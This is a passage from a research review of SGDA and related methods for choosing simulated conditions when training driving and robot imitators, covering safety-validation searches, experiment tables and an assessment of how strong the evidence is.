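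Each additional property doubles the number of outcomes. With 100 targeted runs, three properties allow an average of 12.5 attempts per outcome, five allow about three, and ten allow only about one attempt for every ten outcomes. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalizes 19 driving rules for a benchmark that tests automated vehicles. Treating each rule as a property would create 524,288 outcomes. Many of these would be impossible, but the search would have to identify them.

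Shah and colleagues respond that a few properties are enough to collect varied data. They also let the user give each property a weight between 0 and 1, with the remainder going to its opposite. In their example, the user cares a lot about collisions and slightly less about speeding than about staying within the limit. Avoiding collisions gets a weight of 0.1, so colliding gets 0.9. Staying within the limit gets 0.6, so speeding gets 0.4. The weight of an outcome is the product of its parts:

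| | Within limit | Speeding |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Collision | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |

SGDA multiplies each outcome's shortfall by its weight, so a shortfall of 40 runs counts as 21.6 for collisions within the limit but 1.6 for speeding without a collision. This directs the search toward the outcomes the user cares about without changing the selection step. Because the weights are themselves products, the user cannot favor both collisions within the limit and speeding without a collision over the other two outcomes.

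Chang and colleagues instead rank the rules by priority. Breaking a rule adds $2^m$ to the episode's error value, where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority. In one of their examples, the four rules have values of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so an episode that breaks the first and one of the last two has an error value of 9. This gives the search a single number to maximize, however many rules there are. The method works well for finding the worst failures, but it does not direct the search toward the milder outcomes that an imitator also has to learn.

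SGDA's main computational burden is simulation, because it runs the imitator 200 times per round, while uniform sampling needs no imitator runs to choose conditions. Shah and colleagues report that SGDA's overhead grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, partly because a program may have to check each run against all of them. A program could avoid most of this checking by evaluating the $l$ properties once per run and looking up their combination. Simulated runs are much easier to get than human driving time, so SGDA can be worthwhile if it reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

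### When the imitator can't produce the outcome

SGDA's search runs only the imitator, to save the expert's time. This works if the conditions that make the imitator collide also tend to make the student collide. But an imitator trained on 200 demonstrations with no collisions may never collide where the student would, which would make it a poor stand-in for the student in the cases missing from the data.

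The graded scores help with outcomes such as collisions. Even if the imitator never collides, the search can find the conditions under which it comes closest to the other car, and the student may collide under some of those. The scores help less with hard braking. If the imitator brakes at 4 percent wherever the student occasionally brakes at 80 percent, as in the earlier example of averaging, its braking score hardly varies between conditions, so the score can't guide the search toward those where the student brakes hard.

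Searches for failures face the same problem. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for failures in simulations of a car and a crossing pedestrian, without using how close the two had come to guide the search. Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm, found failures in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods found none. Better exploration could also help SGDA find rare conditions, but it can't find a behavior that the imitator doesn't show under any condition.

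The opposite error is also possible. A poor imitator may drift into the path of a car that the student would avoid. The search counts these runs as collisions, but the student crosses safely when demonstrating under the same conditions. These demonstrations help correct the imitator's false collisions but add no real ones to the data.

The random runs at the start of each search partly protect against these problems, because their conditions don't depend on the imitator. If the student collides under 2 percent of conditions, 100 random conditions contain two such cases on average, with a 13 percent chance of containing none. In the first round, SGDA selects half of its pool at random, so on average it records the student under one of the two. Recording the student under 100 uniformly drawn conditions would yield two on average. SGDA should therefore yield at least half as many examples as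 uniform sampling in that round, even if its targeted runs contribute nothing. It yields more than uniform sampling only if the targeted runs find more collisions than the random runs they replace.

The selection step helps in later rounds if the imitator behaves unusually where the student collides (in the worked example, it sped), but it can make matters worse if the imitator behaves normally there. Suppose the student collided under 2 of the previous round's 100 conditions, while the imitator crossed normally under all 100. Collisions get a weight of 1, but the imitator never collides, so the new pool may contain no conditions filed under that outcome. Normal crossings have $N=100$ and $M=98$, so their weight is only 0.02. If the new pool contains other outcomes with higher weights, SGDA will favor those over normal crossings, even though the conditions where the student would collide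 are filed as normal crossings.

Repeated rounds can overcome this once the data contains a few real collisions. After training on them, the imitator may start to collide under similar conditions, and the next search can look for more collisions near those conditions. Shah and colleagues recommend larger pools and more rounds for very rare outcomes, since SGDA's match rate for hard braking fell steeply when hard braking occurred in fewer than 10 percent of episodes. A developer could also search with the expert itself if the expert is a program that can run any number of episodes, but not if the expert is a human student.

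### Searching only for failures

Engineers already use related searches to test automated vehicles and aircraft systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. Each goal has its own kind of search, and a developer could record the expert under the conditions found by any of these searches.

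*Falsification* is the search for an episode that violates a stated requirement, such as staying at least five meters from other vehicles. An optimizer measures how close each simulated episode came to a violation, then proposes conditions that should bring the next episode closer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that falsification can handle much larger systems than methods that check every possibility, but generally can't prove that a system has no failures.

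Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, use an upper-confidence-bound rule for falsification, but apply it differently from SGDA. They divide the range of each setting, such as a car's speed, into intervals. The rule favors intervals that have produced many violations or that the search has seldom tried. In seven driving scenarios, this search found slightly fewer but more diverse violations than one that concentrated on the most productive intervals.

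They also searched for a combination of violations. A car had to stay at least five meters away from each of five other cars at an intersection, and the search looked for an episode in which it came too close to all five. A search that counted only the full combination as a failure found no examples. A search that ranked the five requirements and built up from partial violations found one when it ran five simulations in parallel. Many of SGDA's outcomes are also combinations, so a gradual search like this might help it reach the rarest ones.

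*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. A reinforcement-learning agent plays the part of the environment, and at each step it chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the car's sensors. In Lee and colleagues' version, its reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

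where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the episode was from failure, and $p(x\mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for the most probable way to do so.

*Importance sampling* can estimate how often failures occur with fewer runs than ordinary random sampling, which needs about $1/(p\epsilon^2)$ runs to estimate a probability $p$ with a relative error of $\epsilon$. For an event with a probability of 1 in 500 and an error of 10 percent, that is 50,000 runs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use the *cross-entropy method*. It samples conditions, runs an episode in each, picks out the most dangerous episodes (typically 1 to 20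 percent), shifts the sampling distribution toward their conditions and repeats. Importance weights, the probability ratios described earlier, then correct the estimate for this shift. In simulated highway driving, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, so a 1-in-500 event would at best occur in 1 run out of 25.

These searches can produce many nearly identical failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of falsification, which tends to converge on the most likely or most severe failure. For example, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians and used adaptive stress testing to find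 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked too close to a car that had already stopped.

Corso and colleagues then rewarded each failure for its distance from those already found, much like SGDA's bonus. With the same number of search steps, 15 of the 25 failures were still of the original kind. In 4 others the car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car came too close to the first. The original failures provide little information about the driver, because a stopped car can't avoid a pedestrian who walks into it, and demonstrations of them would mostly show an expert keeping the car stopped.

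Importance sampling has a milder version of this problem. An ideal sampler draws each kind of failure in the same proportion as in ordinary traffic, so a kind that makes up 1 percent of failures also makes up 1 percent of the samples. In practice, the sampler may miss that kind entirely, because the cross-entropy method can learn only from failures it has already drawn.

A search can therefore look successful while adding little variety. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures both the share of generated episodes that end in failure and how much of the full range of failures they cover. Finding the same crash every time would give a perfect score on the first measure but a low one on the second.

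A varied set of failures would still leave gaps in an imitator's training, because it omits unusual successes such as a hard stop that prevents a crash. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that searches for failures produce tests for a policy rather than models of behavior. When Shah and colleagues searched for any departure from ordinary driving, 53 percent of the resulting training data came from a single outcome, in which the expert braked hard and stopped without colliding.

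Lee and colleagues used a version of adaptive stress testing, which they call *differential*, to compare a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system with the one it was to replace. It runs two systems in parallel and looks for conditions under which one fails and the other does not. This version suits imitation better because, applied to an expert and an imitator, it would search directly for differences in outcome and would not need the imitator as a stand-in. But it would have to run the expert in every trial, so it is practical only if the expert is a program.

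None of these methods, including SGDA, examines why the policy behaved as it did. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that this matters because one collision may come from noticing another car too late and another from unstable steering, and the two call for different training data. To find the cause, their method measures which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain the policy was and how erratically its commands changed. A vision-language model turns these measurements into a written diagnosis, which a language model uses to design new scenarios. Do and colleagues report that driving policies retrained on these scenarios are more robust than policies retrained on scenarios from earlier generators. For a model of the student driver, the diagnosis would have to explain why the imitator differs from the student, not just why it crashes, since some of its collisions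 correctly reproduce the student's.

### Counterexamples with a coverage measure

Training a policy on one failure may not prevent similar failures in other settings. Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, trained a driving policy on one simulated accident at a time. After each accident, a planning program calculated the first moment the car could have detected the danger and the last moment it could have avoided the collision, then generated safe paths that started between the two. An accident with an obstacle on a straight road produced 74 safe paths and about 67,000 training images. The retrained policy avoided the obstacle on the straight road in all 50 test runs, but failed in all 50 on a curved road. It succeeded on both roads only after training on an accident from the curved road as well.

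*Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dang, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of correction with a measure of *coverage*. The goal is to replace a controller that takes a lot of computation to run with a neural network that imitates it. The method divides the space of states into a grid of equal cells with sides $2\epsilon$ long, so that along each axis no state is more than $\epsilon$ from the center of its cell. It first runs the original controller, the expert, from a range of starting states and keeps at most one training example per cell. After training, a falsification tool searches for *counterexamples*, which are runs where the network violates a stated requirement.

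The method takes the states along these failed runs and discards any in cells that the training data already covers. It gives priority to the remaining states next to covered cells, because the network's behavior should extend more easily to nearby situations. It then runs the expert from the selected states, adds the new examples to the training data and retrains the network. Many similar failures add little more data than one would, because they pass through many of the same cells.

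The process ends when the falsification tool finds no more counterexamples, when the counterexamples reach no new cells, or after a set number of rounds. Only the first outcome counts as success, and even that does not prove that the network always meets the requirement. If counterexamples remain but reach no new cells, the grid is probably too coarse.

Dang and colleagues tested this on a simulated flying robot with two thrusters. They calculated the size of the range of performance requirements that the network and the expert each failed to meet. The network's range was 2.12 times as large as the expert's after the first round, 1.52 times after the second and 1.25 times after the fifth. The network still couldn't hold the robot as close to its target as the expert did. They did not compare the method with training on the same amount of uniformly chosen data, so it is unclear how much of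 the improvement came from the counterexamples rather than from having more data.

The method also depends on an expert that meets the requirement. It allows the network to differ from the expert wherever the network does equally well or better, and collects new data only where the network fails. If a network imitating the student driver never collided, it would produce no counterexamples to a rule against collisions, and the process would stop even though the network reproduced none of the student's collisions.

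A grid of states can reveal gaps that you can't see from a few broad outcomes, but the number of cells grows quickly. The flying robot has six state variables, and dividing each into ten intervals would make a million cells. Adding another car's position and velocity in two dimensions would raise this to ten billion. SGDA has to cover only eight outcomes in its driving experiments, however many variables describe the scene. But one recorded collision is enough to make an outcome look covered, even if most of the ways to reach it are missing from the data.

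## What did the driving experiment with chosen environments find?

Shah and colleagues compared SGDA with three other ways of choosing environments, including uniform sampling. With the same number of demonstrations, imitators trained with SGDA matched the expert's outcome more often in all four experiments. The advantage was clearest on several outcomes that imitators trained with uniform sampling never reproduced. The experiment was small, and apparently nobody has repeated it.

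### The setup

The test scene was the CARLA intersection described earlier, with a second car that rushed across it and ignored traffic laws. The eight outcomes were combinations of collisions, halts and hard braking, defined as braking at more than 40 percent of the maximum.

The two experts were CARLA's built-in autopilot and a neural network that Shah and colleagues had trained on two hours of human driving. The human driver used a steering wheel and pedals, with instructions to cross as quickly as possible and avoid collisions if possible. Both experts drove straight across, and the autopilot also turned left and right in separate experiments. In the turns, the imitator controlled only the throttle while the autopilot steered.

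Each imitator was a small network trained by behavior cloning. It received the position and motion of its own car and, when the second car was in view, a noisy estimate of that car's position and speed.

Every method used 400 demonstrations: 200 under uniformly drawn conditions and 100 more from each of two rounds. Besides SGDA and uniform sampling, the comparison included two searches that had the same number of simulated runs as SGDA:

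- *Any-departure search* looked for conditions where the imitator did anything other than cross without colliding, halting or braking hard.
- *Separate-property search* divided its effort equally among collisions, halts and hard braking, without looking for combinations.

### The expert trained on human driving

The test set for each experiment had 500 expert episodes, including at least 20 of every outcome. The imitators then drove under the same conditions. The table below shows the match rates for the expert trained on human driving. The last row combines the others, weighting each outcome by its number of test episodes.

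| What the expert did | Test episodes | SGDA | Separate-property | Any-departure | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 197 | 94% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Braked hard only | 20 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Halted only | 44 | 52% | 41% | 14% | 23% |
| Halted and braked hard | 65 | 78% | 62% | 86% | 57% |
| Collided only | 20 | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Collided and braked hard | 20 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
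| Collided and halted | 94 | 80% | 61% | 79% | 66% |
| Collided, halted and braked hard | 40 | 23% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| All episodes | 500 | 76% | 66% | 68% | 61% |

SGDA matched about 381 of the 500 episodes, and uniform sampling matched about 306. Compared with uniform sampling, SGDA matched about two fewer ordinary crossings and 77 more of the other episodes. Only 28 of those 77 came from the three outcomes with 20 test episodes each. Another 40 came from three outcomes that were more common and in which the expert halted, so the benefit was not confined to the rarest cases.

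The three outcomes that uniform sampling never matched all involve hard braking, which requires an unusual command at the right moment. Of the 145 test episodes with hard braking, SGDA matched 79 and uniform sampling matched 37, all of them safe stops. Rarity alone doesn't explain these failures, because uniform sampling matched half of the episodes in which the expert collided without halting or braking hard, and this outcome was among the rarest. An imitator can probably reproduce such a crash by driving as it usually does while the other car is in the way.

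The match rates don't show what an imitator did when it failed to match the expert. If the expert collided while braking at 45 percent, an imitator that collided while braking at 35 percent counts as a mismatch, just as if it had crossed safely. An imitator with a rate of 0 percent for "collided and braked hard" may still have collided in some of those cases.

### Why searching for any departure was not enough

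Any-departure search treats a safe emergency stop and a crash as equally good finds. Its optimizer kept finding similar conditions despite the bonus for variety, so safe stops with hard braking made up 53 percent of its training data. Ordinary crossings made up another 38 percent, leaving 9 percent for the other six outcomes. Under SGDA, the two largest shares were 24 and 35 percent, leaving 41 percent for the other six.

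The match rates follow this division closely. Any-departure search had the best rate of any method, 86 percent, on safe stops with hard braking, which were the easiest departures to find. But it never matched the other three outcomes that involve hard braking, and on safe halts without hard braking it did worse than uniform sampling, at 14 percent against 23 percent. It still beat uniform sampling by seven percentage points overall because it did much better on two common outcomes.

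Separate-property search spread its effort more widely and matched 40 percent of the episodes in which the expert only braked hard. But when hard braking occurred together with a collision, it matched 0 percent of the episodes without a halt and 5 percent of those with one. This is the best evidence that searching for combinations matters, because separate-property search used the same three properties and the same number of simulated runs as SGDA.

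### The autopilot

The autopilot experiments gave similar results. Each cell in the next table shows the match rate for SGDA, then for uniform sampling, with the number of test episodes in parentheses.

| What the autopilot did | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 91% / 92% (226) | 82% / 88% (191) | 88% / 93% (195) |
| Braked hard only | 15% / 0% (20) | 20% / 0% (20) | 20% / 0% (20) |
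| Halted only | 92% / 34% (67) | 92% / 87% (115) | 73% / 60% (97) |
| Halted and braked hard | 88% / 44% (65) | 65% / 10% (20) | 30% / 0% (20) |
| Collided only | 80% / 50% (20) | 35% / 0% (20) | 80% / 70% (20) |
| Collided and braked hard | 31% / 0% (26) | 37% / 37% (68) | 62% / 16% (55) |
| Collided and halted | 70% / 0% (20) | 90% / 0% (20) | 84% / 38% (37) |
| Collided, halted and braked hard | 20% / 7% (56) | 70% / 20% (46) | 28% / 23% (56) |

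Across the four experiments, SGDA beat uniform sampling on 27 of 32 outcomes, tied on one and lost on four, all on ordinary crossings. It lost by one point with the human-derived expert and by one with the autopilot driving straight, but by six in the left turn and five in the right. With the total fixed at 400 demonstrations, recording more unusual episodes means recording fewer ordinary ones.

The other searches occasionally beat SGDA on an unusual outcome too. When the autopilot collided, halted and braked hard in the right turn, any-departure search matched 39 percent of episodes, separate-property search 34 percent and SGDA 28 percent. When the autopilot drove straight and stopped safely with hard braking, separate-property search matched 91 percent and SGDA 88 percent.

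Combining the outcomes as before gives the overall match rates below. The figures in parentheses are average action errors on the expert's test states.

| Experiment | SGDA | Separate-property | Any-departure | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-derived expert, straight | 76% (0.059) | 66% (0.063) | 68% (0.067) | 61% (0.072) |
| Autopilot, straight | 75% (0.044) | 67% (0.057) | 58% (0.067) | 55% (0.049) |
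| Autopilot, left turn | 72% (0.066) | 59% (0.083) | 61% (0.071) | 61% (0.068) |
| Autopilot, right turn | 70% (0.052) | 61% (0.056) | 56% (0.061) | 58% (0.054) |

SGDA had the lowest action error every time, but often only by a little. In the two turns, its error was only 3 and 4 percent lower than uniform sampling's, while its match rate was 11 and 12 points higher. Ranking the methods by action error could also give the wrong order. When the autopilot drove straight, any-departure search had a much higher error than uniform sampling but matched slightly more outcomes.

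Shah and colleagues also compared the expert's and imitator's paths using *dynamic time warping*, which aligns two sequences that may run at different speeds and measures the distance between them. On average, SGDA's paths were the closest to the expert's in every experiment. SGDA had an advantage on the match rate because it chose its data using the same eight outcomes that define that rate. This second result is useful because the distance between paths doesn't depend on how those outcomes are defined.

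### Raising the braking threshold

In a separate test, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the human-derived expert, using several thresholds for hard braking. They drew 500 test episodes uniformly, without adding rare ones, and checked only whether the imitator crossed the threshold in episodes where the expert did.

Raising the threshold for hard braking from 0.2 to 0.4 of maximum braking barely changed SGDA's match rate, even though it made hard braking less common. At 0.5, where hard braking occurred in fewer than 10 percent of episodes, the match rates of both SGDA and uniform sampling dropped sharply. SGDA's match rate was still higher, but it depended on how often hard braking occurred, even with chosen conditions.

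SGDA can still work when an outcome occurs in fewer than 10 percent of episodes. In the main results, it matched 95 percent of the human-derived expert's "collided only" episodes, which were much rarer than that. Raising the threshold also makes the behavior harder to copy. Shah and colleagues observed that when this expert braked very hard, it did so only for a few moments at the start before easing off, and that the imitators had trouble reproducing this pattern. Such a short peak contributes very little to the training loss, and an imitator that smooths it from 0.55 to 0.45 passes at a threshold of 0.4 but fails at 0.5.

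The match rate fell when braking became both rarer and more extreme, so this test cannot isolate the effect of rarity. A cleaner test would keep the threshold fixed and change how often the second car creates an emergency.

### How strong is the evidence?

Thirteen of the 32 outcomes had exactly 20 test episodes each, so a single episode changes their match rate by five points. SGDA matched 9 of 20 episodes on "collided and braked hard", or 45 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 26 to 66 percent. Uniform sampling matched 0 of 20, with an interval of 0 to 16 percent. That difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of test episodes, but the autopilot's 15 percent against 0 is a difference of only three episodes and could easily be. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched trials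 per policy.

Samples this small are common in robotics, where researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials because a person has to reset the scene after each one (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). That reason doesn't apply here, because both experts were programs in a simulator. Larger samples are practical in simulation. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compared expert and learner over 100 matched episodes at every speed it tested and gave a confidence interval for each success rate.

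Shah and colleagues give one match rate per method and outcome, without error bars, and don't mention training with several random seeds. This is a more serious weakness than the small number of test episodes behind each rate, because more episodes can't reveal whether a training run was lucky. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained the same network for CARLA 12 times with different seeds and found that its success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42 percent. When they examined two networks that differed only in their seed, one braked less readily and hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. Random variation in training can therefore affect the same properties that SGDA's experiment measured.

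The imitators in that study had to interpret camera images of busy streets, so the variation was probably larger than it would be for a small network that receives a few numbers about one other car. SGDA also beat uniform sampling in all four experiments, by 15, 21, 11 and 12 points. By luck alone, it would win all four only one time in 16, and gaps that large would be even less likely. The average advantage is probably real, but the results for individual outcomes are much less certain. The 32 outcomes aren't 32 independent tests, because the eight in each experiment come from the same pair of imitators.

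**A test set with extra rare outcomes.** Requiring at least 20 episodes per outcome makes it possible to measure rare outcomes, but it also raises SGDA's overall advantage. Hard braking occurs in 29 percent of episodes in the test set for the human-derived expert, compared with just over 20 percent in the uniformly drawn set from the threshold test.

A rough correction is possible if the first 20 episodes of each outcome came from the deliberate search for rare cases and the other 340 came from uniform draws. Hard braking then makes up 19 percent of the 340, which agrees fairly well with the threshold test. Weighting the match rates by the outcomes' shares of these 340 episodes gives 82 percent for SGDA and 73 percent for uniform sampling, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. For the autopilot's left turn, the gap shrinks more, from 11 points to 2, because ordinary crossings get more weight and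 SGDA did worse than uniform sampling on them.

On the same assumption, the human-derived expert's three rarest outcomes never occurred in 340 uniform draws, so each probably has a frequency below 1 percent. The 400 demonstrations for uniform sampling would then contain at most about four examples of each, and possibly none. This expert collided in about 28 percent of the 340 episodes, but collisions combined with a particular pattern of braking and halting were rare. The experiment provides little evidence about a driver who collides once in 500 episodes, because the first imitator would then have few or no collisions to learn from.

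**Variation between identical CARLA runs.** The match rate assumes a deterministic simulator, and CARLA does not fully meet that assumption. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated identical CARLA runs and found that positions could deviate from their average by up to 59 centimeters. The deviation stayed within one centimeter only when the computer ran at no more than 75 percent of capacity and the run ended at the first collision. More recently, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, treat each CARLA run as a random draw because fixing the seed does not reproduce it.

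A few centimeters can decide whether two cars touch, so the expert might not always get the same outcome on a second run. Running the expert twice under every test condition would show how high a match rate any imitator could reach. This randomness is unlikely to explain SGDA's advantage, since it affects every method, but it may explain some of the remaining misses.

All the experiments used one intersection and one other car, and stopped after two rounds. Shah and colleagues did not report how well the first imitator did with 200 demonstrations, so the results don't show how much each round contributed. They also did not test SGDA's search combined with random selection, which would separate the benefit of finding varied conditions from the benefit of favoring disagreements. They didn't compare SGDA with DAgger or reweighting either.

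They expect SGDA's lead to grow with more data, but they did not test how many uniform demonstrations it would take to match SGDA's 400. Recording more might not be enough. Codevilla and colleagues trained driving networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, and the networks trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. The researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in the data.

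The expert also differed from the student driver in being a neural network, although its training data came from a person. It was therefore never distracted or tired and could demonstrate any number of episodes. A network may also be easier than a human for another network to copy. Shah and colleagues list modeling people who are training in a simulator as future work.

### No replication so far

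As of December 2026, the experiment appears to have no published replication or direct follow-up. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists SGDA only as a 2023 preprint in the January 2026 version of its entry for the lead researcher, Ameesh Shah. Shah's 2026 dissertation, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, covers other subjects: reinforcement learning from logical task descriptions, dividing tasks among several agents, learning such descriptions from examples, and robots that improve by reviewing their own attempts.

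The closest later method, Dang and colleagues' counterexample-guided training, targets violations of a requirement rather than differences from the expert, so its results neither confirm nor contradict SGDA's.

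## What have later trials of targeted collection found?

Later trials on robots compared targeted data with equal amounts of untargeted data and found clear gains, though some depend on details of the design. Trials on driving models report fewer collisions but rarely include that comparison. All of these trials measure success, such as inserting a pen into a holder or avoiding a crash, rather than whether an imitator repeats the expert's errors, which the SGDA experiment was designed to test.

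### Retrying failures and filling gaps

*Mulligan* chooses the starting positions and angles of the objects a robot has to handle, which serve as the environment condition. The method relies on failures being concentrated in a small part of the range, and the researchers checked this in a simulated task where a robot arm fits a square nut over a peg. They ran one policy 50 times from each of 80 starting states. It succeeded in 86 percent of attempts overall, but the hardest 20 states accounted for 95 percent of its failures. The policy failed in about 53 percent of attempts from those states and about 1 percent from the rest.

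If every state had been equally hard, the 20 with the worst records would still have accounted for about 36 percent of the failures by chance, so most of the concentration is real. Gaps in the training data don't explain it either, because the training episodes started from evenly spread states. However, the concentration was measured for only one policy on one task. For that policy, 100 episodes from the hardest quarter of states would contain about 53 failures, compared with about 14 in 100 uniformly drawn episodes.

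In each round, the robot first attempts the task without help from 50 new starting states. The method then chooses the starting states for the next batch of supervised episodes. It begins with the exact states from which the robot has just failed, giving priority to attempts that went wrong earliest in the task. These usually fill at most half of the batch on the real robot. The rest of the batch fills gaps in the data. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of all starting states used or chosen so far, the next one is

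$$s_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_s\;\min_{y\in\mathcal P}\lVert s-y\rVert,$$

the state farthest from its nearest neighbor in $\mathcal P$. Suppose there is only one coordinate, from 0 to 1, and the data has states at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method would add 1.0, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbor, and then 0.5.

The robot attempts the task from each chosen state while a human operator watches and takes over when it goes wrong. The policy then retrains on the human-controlled parts of successful episodes. Unlike SGDA, this method doesn't need a simulator to search for difficult conditions, because it reuses failures from the robot's evaluation.

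Observed failures can also be a better guide than a developer's guesses. For a task in which the robot presses a rope into two clips, the researchers tested eight geometric measures of difficulty, and none predicted failure consistently. They later found that the bend in the rope's path at the first clip did seem to matter. Success fell from 17.6 percent with the straightest paths to 2.5 percent with the sharpest bends.

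### How much of the gain comes from targeting?

The real-robot trial had three tasks: putting a pen into a holder with about 1 millimeter of clearance, placing a nut on a peg, and routing a rope. The comparison method was HG-DAgger, in which a human takes over when necessary, with starting states drawn uniformly. Each approach began with 100 demonstrations, followed by five rounds of 50 supervised episodes (100 for the rope). The researchers tested the policies from the same 50 starting states, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. The table shows success after the last round.

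| Task | Uniform starting states | Targeted starting states | Targeted, with action selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| Nut | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Rope | 18% | 28% | 34% |

*Mulligan* emphasizes the differences between the first and last columns, which are 34, 10 and 16 percentage points. But the last column also uses a different learner, in which a second network, trained on failures as well as successes, scores several actions proposed by the policy and the robot takes the highest-scoring one. The middle column uses the same learner as the uniform policy, and its gains are 22, 8 and 10 points. With 50 attempts per policy, only the gain on the pen is statistically significant. Averaged over all rounds, the gains were 11.7, 10.9 and 6.0 points, and none is likely to be due to chance.

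Even the middle column does not isolate the effect of choosing starting states. The policy with action selection ran during collection in the later rounds, so it influenced the data. Although the episode budgets were equal, the targeted datasets also contained 19, 28 and 8 percent more human-controlled moments on the three tasks, because operators sometimes recorded an extra full demonstration after a correction.

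The simulated nut task gives a cleaner comparison because every version started with the same demonstrations, collected 100 more episodes and used action selection. The researchers trained five policies for each version.

| Choice of starting states | Full demonstrations after corrections | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | No | 85.7% |
| Evenly spread | No | 89.6% |
| Evenly spread | Yes | 91.5% |
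| Past failures and gaps | No | 92.7% |
| Past failures and gaps | Yes | 93.5% |

Half of the 7.8-point gain came from spreading the starting states evenly, which requires no information about failures. Random draws leave clusters and gaps. A *Sobol sequence*, a standard way to place points evenly, avoids many of them. Using past failures added about another 3 points. The full demonstrations then added less than 1 point, which is within the variation between training runs.

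Spacing the initial demonstrations evenly also helped, raising success from 70.8 to 79.0 percent on this task and from 49.0 to 52.6 percent on a version where the nut and peg could start in a much wider range of positions. A developer should therefore compare targeted collection with evenly spread conditions as well as random ones. Shah and colleagues compared SGDA only with uniformly random draws, and its lead might have been smaller against a more even spread.

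With the same learner and no action selection, targeted collection beat uniform sampling on the narrower task by 8.4 points after the initial demonstrations and by 8.5, 3.6 and 1.8 points after the next three rounds. The lead shrank as both policies approached perfect success. On the wider task, the corresponding leads were 3.3, 8.5, 11.1 and 7.6 points. In three of these rounds, the targeted method also used information about which regions of the fixed test set had been difficult, although it never trained on the test states. Its leads in those rounds were not consistently larger than in the others, so this information probably doesn't explain the result.

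### Full demonstrations after corrections

If the robot drops a pen and the operator takes over, the recording shows how to pick up a dropped pen, but not how to carry it without dropping it. In *Mulligan*, the operator could therefore return the objects to the same starting state and demonstrate the whole task, which the researchers call a *counterfactual demonstration*. Each one replaced a gap-filling episode in the budget. Operators recorded 9 to 17 of them per 50 episodes on the pen and nut tasks.

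These demonstrations made a large difference early on. After one round, the pen policy succeeded in 38 percent of attempts with them and 14 percent without them. After two rounds, it succeeded in 47 percent with them and 48 percent without. On the nut task, success was 34 percent with the demonstrations and 28 percent without them after one round, and 54 percent and 40 percent after two, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the third and fourth. Ordinary corrections apparently teach the intended behavior too, but more slowly.

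A model of the student driver would also need full demonstrations, because corrections alone, like DAgger's labels, don't show whether the student would have crashed. But this method trains only on successful episodes, so it would discard any full demonstration that includes a crash.

The method would also need a different definition of failure. A developer would retry the conditions under which the imitator and the student reached different outcomes, rather than those under which the imitator crashed. Finding these conditions would require the student to drive under all 50 test conditions in every round, which would double the student's driving if each batch also had 50 episodes. In the robot trial, the human and robot together completed 98 percent of the collection episodes, so there were almost no expert failures to copy, and succeeding was nearly the same as matching the expert's outcome.

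### Choosing tasks by their estimated influence

Developers sometimes can't record demonstrations where the robot will work, such as in a customer's home. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which tasks to record elsewhere. A vision-language model takes a video of the target task and images of the available rooms, and proposes related tasks. A person or a program demonstrates each one a few times. The method then estimates how much more data from each task would help.

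It does this with a small set of demonstrations of the target task. Let $w_k$ be the weight of demonstration $k$ in training and $L_{\text{target}}$ the trained policy's average error on the target demonstrations. The estimated usefulness of task $\phi$, with demonstrations $D_\phi$, is

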